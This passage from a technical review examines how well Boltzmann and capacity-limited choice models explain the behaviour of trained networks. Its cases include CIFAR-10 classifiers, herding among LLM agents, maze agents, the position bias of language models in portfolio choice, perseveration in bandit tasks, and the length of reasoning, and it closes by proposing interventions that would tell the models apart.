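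The stricter version is only slightly harder to pass. Suppose the shared reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. A network meets the condition on switching actions if cats are the most common class among the images it labels "cat", and likewise for the other labels. If every network meets this condition, suitable information costs always exist. For example, let the information used by a network with accuracy *q* have cost q², and let that network's cost multiplier be 1/(2q). A network that is right 70% of the time then has a net reward of 0.7 − 0.49/1.4, or 0.350. If it used the information of a network that is right 60% or 80% of the time, its net reward would be 0.343. The same construction works for any set of accuracies, so 20 reasonably competent classifiers will pass whatever kinds of mistakes they make.

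A Boltzmann classifier would also pass. CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, so favoring one label would not help a capacity-limited classifier. Its adapted default is therefore roughly uniform, which makes the two models nearly identical.

### What the inferred rewards predict

Since many reward functions pass, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also looked for the sparsest one, which explains the labels with the fewest and smallest rewards. For VGG16 with the first learning-rate schedule, the reward was 170.69 for a correctly labeled truck and 1.43 for a correctly labeled ship. They conclude that this network prioritizes trucks about 100 times more than ships. But with the second schedule, the reward for ships was 12 times that for trucks, and with the third the two were about equal. The value of trucks did not change between schedules, so the inferred priorities probably reflect small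 differences in the networks' errors and how the method chooses among rewards that fit equally well.

They also used the fitted model to predict the accuracy of networks that they had not used to fit it. They trained 11 networks of each architecture on images with added random noise, whose variance ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1. For a variance halfway between two steps, they averaged the rewards of the two neighboring networks and calculated the expected accuracy from those rewards and the fitted cost. They then trained networks at the intermediate variances and compared their accuracy with the predictions. The average error for a class was at most 5.9 percentage points, and the average for an architecture was between 2.7 and 4.2 points.

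That accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. A network trained at a variance of 1.05 probably performs much like those trained at 1.0 and 1.1, so averaging their accuracies might predict its accuracy just as well. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy did not report that comparison or fit a rival model. They also treated the networks' output probabilities as choice probabilities. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 for a photograph of a cat, they count it as choosing correctly 70% of the time, although a user who took the network's top label would always get "cat" for that photograph.

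### Language-model agents and herding

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, report that language-model agents also meet the conditions for rationally inattentive choice. They tested models from the LLaMA, Mistral and ChatGPT families on tasks that include detecting hate speech and judging the quality of products from reviews. In one kind of agent, a language model turns a text into a few simple measurements, and a separate program updates a belief by Bayes' rule and picks the best action. That program maximizes utility by design, so when the agent passes the test, the result reveals little about the language model. They also test language models without the added program, but a pass is then informative only if the rewards are restricted, for the same reason as with the classifiers.

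In the same paper, Jain and Krishnamurthy also prove that when such agents act one after another and see the earlier decisions, they eventually all choose the same action, which economists call herding. Once the earlier decisions favor one action strongly enough, an agent's own evidence can't outweigh them. Its action then doesn't depend on the text it read, so its behavior is state-insensitive and its policy complexity is zero.

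The later agents use all their evidence, and they ignore the text in front of them only because their beliefs are already strong. An observer who saw only these agents might instead infer that they have little capacity to process information. Hiding the earlier decisions from them would distinguish the two explanations. A herding agent would go back to following its own evidence, while a capacity-limited agent with a frozen default would still lean toward the default.

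### Maze agents with more than one goal

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) contains the most extensive Boltzmann fit to trained agents. Brown and Young trained small networks to find an object, such as a red cross, in a randomly generated 8-by-8 maze. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, and every other step lost 0.1. They trained 108 agents on either one goal or two goals in sequence, and another 190 with an irrelevant second object in the maze, for a total of 298.

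Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, which didn't have to include its training goal. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any. For each agent they fitted one score per object, so that the odds of choosing one object over another depend only on the difference between their scores. This is the Boltzmann model, applied to goals instead of single moves. On average across almost all of the 298 agents, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in 90% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near ties.

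The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, even though their training never required them to choose between two rewarded objects. On average, the observed outcomes diverged from a uniform guess by 0.37 nats, and from the Boltzmann model with the best possible scores for each agent by 0.092 nats. Sampling variation in 100 episodes would produce only about 0.01, so most of the remaining error is a real departure from the model.

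A default wouldn't explain that departure. If an agent had a habit of going to crosses, the habit would add the same amount to the log odds in every maze with a cross, and that amount would be included in the fitted score for crosses. The scores therefore can't separate habits from likings. A habit of moving in one direction, say to the right, would mostly disappear from these data, because Brown and Young placed the objects at random and recorded only which one the agent reached.

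Accidents are a more likely cause. Suppose an agent prefers object A to B and B to C, each by 80% to 20%. Both preferences have odds of 4 to 1, so the Boltzmann model predicts that the agent will prefer A to C by 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the agent bumps into one object or the other by accident in a fifth of the mazes, the same two 80% preferences imply only 88% for A over C. Differences in distance would have a similar effect. Brown and Young could test this, since their mazes contain objects at many distances, but their analysis pools the distances.

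### Earlier goals that persist

The agents' training histories are better evidence of something like a default. Agents that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds afterward. Brown and Young explain this with a model of training that gives each color and shape a value. Training on a goal raises the values of its color and shape until they total 1/τ, or about 1.43, where τ is a fitted constant of 0.698. This total implies that the agent reaches its goal about 81% of the time.

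In a simplified version in which all features are equally easy to learn and start at zero, the steps are as follows:

1. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 0.72 each.
2. A red cross is already worth 0.72 because it is red, so training on it adds only another 0.72, split between red and cross.
3. Red ends at 1.07, diamond at 0.72 and cross at 0.36.

In this version, an agent that last trained to reach a red cross prefers a black diamond to a black cross. The real agents learned some features more easily than others. Cross was the strongest feature, and black, the color of the walls, was the weakest. Brown and Young still found the predicted pattern on average. Features shared by both goals gained value, and a new feature gained less if the agent already valued the other feature of its goal.

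Mathematically, each stage of training changes the feature values as little as possible (measured by the model's own learning rates) to reach the required total. This resembles the KL penalty for deviating from a reference policy, where the reference is the agent's earlier behavior. Neither limits how much information about the state the agent can use.

Brown and Young's model, with 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents, had an error of 0.151 nats. A version that used only the last training stage had an error of 0.204, so earlier training matters. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.153.

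These agents also trained with a small entropy bonus, which already pushed them toward Boltzmann behavior. Random goal placement kept them from forming the kind of default that could explain the behavior of the coin agent, whose coin was always in the same place.

### A language model's preference for option A

Language models let researchers observe choice probabilities more directly. Before producing a token, a language model gives every possible token a score called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly the Boltzmann model, with logits as rewards. This equivalence alone is not evidence about the network's goals, since any set of probabilities is a Boltzmann distribution for some rewards. The empirical question is whether the logits act like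 rewards when the wording or the list of options changes.

Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, described by expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason first. The sample ranged from open models with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The experimenters read the open models' logits directly and sampled answers repeatedly from most of the others.

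All 12 models favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts, and their rankings of three portfolios almost never formed a cycle. A formula that rewards return and penalizes risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' logit differences.

The models did badly on two other tests. In the first, A and B were the same portfolio, so a model without a preference between labels should split its probability equally. In the second, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both A and B, which should leave the odds between A and B unchanged. The table gives results for six of the models. Its last column gives the change in odds that would produce Buchanan and Foster's index if the change were the same in every menu.

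| Model | Probability on the less favored label, identical options | Change in the odds of A against B after adding a worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 42% | Factor of 1.2 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 40% | Factor of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | Factor of 6 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | About 0% | Factor of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | About 0% | Factor of 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | About 0% | Factor of 15 |

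A default could explain the first failure. When the portfolios are identical, only the default remains in the capacity-limited formula for the odds. Buchanan and Foster's statistical model includes a term of the same form, a constant advantage for the label A. They remove it by showing every pair in both orders and taking half the difference between the two logit gaps. This is the same correction as subtracting a default over labels.

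All the open models except Gemma 4 favored the first option. Each portfolio appeared equally often under each label, so a default that had adapted to these questions would favor no label. To explain the result, the default would have to be fixed beforehand, and the models may have acquired it in training. A preference for the letter A would fit equally well, but few people would take that seriously as a goal, so the usual difficulty of telling a habit from a preference matters less here.

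It is less clear whether the lean is constant. For Gemma 4 to put almost no probability on one of two identical options, the lean has to be at least 8 nats. At the rate Buchanan and Foster estimate for that model, this is equivalent to about six percentage points of expected return. If a default caused the lean, Gemma 4 would often pick a clearly worse portfolio because of its label. But Buchanan and Foster report that the position bias matters only when the options are identical or nearly so. The perfect scores for choosing the better portfolio don't settle this, because they come from data with the position effect already removed.

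The same data could show whether the default is frozen. For each pair of portfolios, half the sum of the two logit gaps measures the lean, because the reward cancels in the sum. A frozen default would give the same value for every pair. If the value shrinks as the portfolios become more different, the network has learned something closer to a rule for breaking ties.

A default over labels can't explain the second failure, because the correction for position removes the default's effect there too. The Boltzmann and capacity-limited formulas can't explain it either, since in both, adding an option that is always worse than the others doesn't change the odds between them. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the same sensitivity to position causes both failures, and they describe the two scores as strongly related. However, the correlation across the 12 models in their results is only about 0.24,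 and Gemma 2 is nearly neutral between identical options but changes its odds a great deal when a third option appears.

They also observe that the order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable while their strength varies. This would happen if the effective temperature, or λ, depended on the length of the menu. An observer could still infer which portfolio the model ranks higher, but would need to estimate the scale separately for each kind of menu to infer by how much.

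In a final experiment, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model toward two chosen levels of risk aversion and report that its choices closely matched the targets. They trained it on the log odds that the Boltzmann formula assigns to each target, so its later fit to that formula results from the training. The experiment shows that developers can install a reward in this form, but it doesn't test which form a network's choices take without such training.

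### Choices that repeat themselves

In a two-armed bandit, an agent chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown chances of a reward. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave this task to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 as a game about finding gold on Planet X or Planet Y. Each prompt listed the results of all earlier trips. They did 200 runs of 100 trips for each combination of model, payoffs and sampling settings.

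When both planets gave a reward on 25% of trips, the models almost always started with planet X and then rarely switched. At temperature zero, at least 80% of trips went to one planet in 90% to 97% of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after 3% of unrewarded trips, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. People in an earlier experiment divided their trips about evenly.

Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model in which the agent updates each planet's value after every trip and chooses by the Boltzmann formula. They capped β, the inverse of the temperature, at 5, and their estimates of β were 4.99 or higher in nearly every setting. They interpret this as a real tendency toward deterministic choice. But even at the cap, the formula predicts too much switching. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a planet where a quarter of trips succeed keeps a value near 0.25, and a planet where no trip has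 succeeded has a value of 0. With β at 5, the agent would switch from the first planet to the second on 1/(1 + exp(1.25)) of its trips, or about 22%.

A default would explain most of the difference if it adapts during the run. Gershman's formula for perseveration in people adds a term for each option, the logarithm of how often the agent recently chose it. If a model has chosen Y on 97% of recent trips, this term alone makes it choose Y again 97% of the time, regardless of the planets' rewards. A fixed default toward X can explain the first choice but not repeated choices of Y. At temperature 1, DeepSeek chose the two planets equally often over all runs but strongly favored one planet within individual runs, so about half the runs must have settled on Y. The network's weights don't change during a run, so the adaptation must come from the list of earlier trips in the prompt.

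This explanation may be too easy, since a term that rewards repetition fits any repetitive behavior. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adding perseveration to the fit could show whether the ceiling on β comes from the models or from a misspecified formula. A comparison on new runs would be a fair test, because a default that follows recent choices gives definite predictions of how soon a run locks in.

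Sticking with one planet also lost the models no rewards in this task. When both planets paid the same, the models collected about 25 rewards per 100 trips, as any strategy would. In the other condition, X paid 75% of the time and Y 25%. In most settings the models chose X on at least 95% of trips, but they had also favored X at the start. Wang and colleagues report no condition in which Y was better or the payoffs reversed halfway through. Either would show whether a model stops repeating a choice when repeating it loses rewards. They also report no runs with the planets in the opposite order, so the first choice could reflect the letter X or its place in the prompt.

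### Look-ahead and the length of reasoning

Planning helps little in these tasks, so they can't test the fixed-depth model. Game-playing networks are better suited to that. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of the chess program Leela Chess Zero that proposes a move without searching. They found that the network represents good future moves, and that disturbing those representations in certain positions changes the move it chooses now.

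A network can look ahead within a single calculation, as the fixed-depth model assumes. The model also assumes that nothing beyond a certain step affects the choice, which needs separate evidence. One could sort chess puzzles by how many moves pass before the winning idea produces an advantage, then check for the sudden drop in accuracy that a fixed depth would cause. Networks that choose a move in one pass have a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps they can work through in sequence.

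Language models that write out their reasoning can escape that limit by writing more. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) tested whether models write more reasoning for harder problems. Each problem gave the model a table of trials, with 3 to 16 yes-or-no variables and an outcome for each trial. The model had to find the two variables that determined the outcome under a stated logical rule. The number of possible pairs rises from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16.

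Responses grew steadily longer as the number of variables and the number of trials increased. They were also longer for rules such as "exactly one of the two is true", where a single trial eliminates fewer pairs. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason at length, stayed close to perfect under every rule. DeepSeek-V3 got worse on the harder rules as the number of variables grew, and when it had to answer immediately, its accuracy soon fell toward chance.

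The models also changed their method. With few variables they mostly checked one pair after another, and with more they tended to go through the trials and strike out the pairs that didn't fit. This is evidence that models use their resources rationally without a reward for doing so, though Hu and colleagues overstate it by calling it compelling. Another language model classified the methods and agreed with human labels on 86% of a test set, and problem size explained only a modest part of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.16 in the best regression).

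A model could also write longer responses to longer problems without trading off effort against reward, because a bigger table takes more text to work through. Response length grew roughly linearly with the number of variables, while the number of pairs grows quadratically, which is a stronger sign of economy. To show that a model weighs effort against reward, experimenters would have to keep the problem the same and vary the reward for a correct answer.

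The results count against a single fixed planning depth for models that reason in text. A variable amount of planning, as in Jacob and colleagues' latent inference budgets, fits the results better. The capacity-limited model predicts that errors in the immediate answers come from a default. Hu and colleagues could check this by testing whether the errors cluster on a few pairs, such as the first two variables in the list, since random noise would spread them across all pairs.

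### Average answers to unfamiliar inputs

A trained network can also appear to have a default when its input is unlike its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that as inputs become less familiar, a network's output often moves toward a constant. That constant is often close to the best answer one could give without seeing the input. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs activating the network's learned features less, so that the constant terms built into its layers determine more of the output.

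Suppose developers train a network to estimate from a photograph the probability that a part is sound, and 80% of the parts in the training data are sound. For a badly blurred photograph, the network would output roughly 80%, the best constant estimate. If more cracked parts start arriving after training, the estimate for blurred photographs stays the same, like a fixed default, and developers can calculate it in advance from the training data.

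The constant depends on the training objective. Without any information, a network rewarded for correct decisions rather than accurate estimates does best by always passing the part, as the capacity-limited inspector does when λ is very large.

The capacity-limited model has one λ for all states, so it predicts the same pull toward the default for familiar and unfamiliar parts. In Kang and colleagues' results, the pull gets stronger as the inputs get less familiar. The model can match this only if λ rises with unfamiliarity, much as explaining people's errors in Dean and Neligh's experiments required assuming that some states are harder to tell apart than others. A blurred photograph also gives the network little information, so an estimate of 80% is a reasonable belief and not a sign that the network is leaving out information it has.

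Both ways of inferring rewards go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the network passes blurred parts 80% of the time, whether or not they are cracked. A Boltzmann observer infers that the network gets more reward for passing blurred, cracked parts than for rejecting them. An observer who subtracts a default of 80% infers that it gets the same reward for passing blurred parts as for rejecting them. The network's reward for catching a crack may be unchanged, so an observer should leave out unfamiliar inputs or estimate λ for them separately.

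Researchers later changed the default deliberately in language models. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those answers are "I don't know", the model tends to give that answer too. This is stronger evidence for a frozen default than a fit to existing behavior, because the model's behavior changed after the researchers changed the fine-tuning data.

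The coin agent may or may not have reverted to a constant answer. If the same moves reached the coin's old location in every level, an agent with a constant answer would end up there regardless of where the coin was. If the route varied, the agent must have used information about the level to get there, so reverting to a constant can't be the whole explanation.

### Interventions that researchers have tried on networks

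The four interventions that separate the observation models are a new mix of states, higher stakes, an added option and a delay before consequences. The table shows how closely the network studies match each one.

| Study | New mix of states | Higher stakes | Added option | Delayed consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy | No, classes always equally common | No | No | No |
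| Brown and Young | No | No | New pairs of objects, but no duplicates | Distances vary, not analyzed |
| Buchanan and Foster | No | No | Yes, one worse than the others | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Only one planet's payoff rate rises | No | No |
| Hu and colleagues | No | No | More candidate answers, in harder problems | No |

Only Buchanan and Foster ran one of the four on its own, and they added an option that every model predicts the network will ignore. Adding a duplicate option, such as portfolio B listed again as option C, would distinguish between the models better.

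Changing the mix of states is the easiest intervention on image classifiers. Developers could retrain the same architecture with cats making up 2% of the images instead of 10%, and see whether it misses a larger share of the cats, as it should if its default adapts to the mix. They could then raise the reward for every correct label. For language models, stating a larger sum of money in the prompt might be enough.
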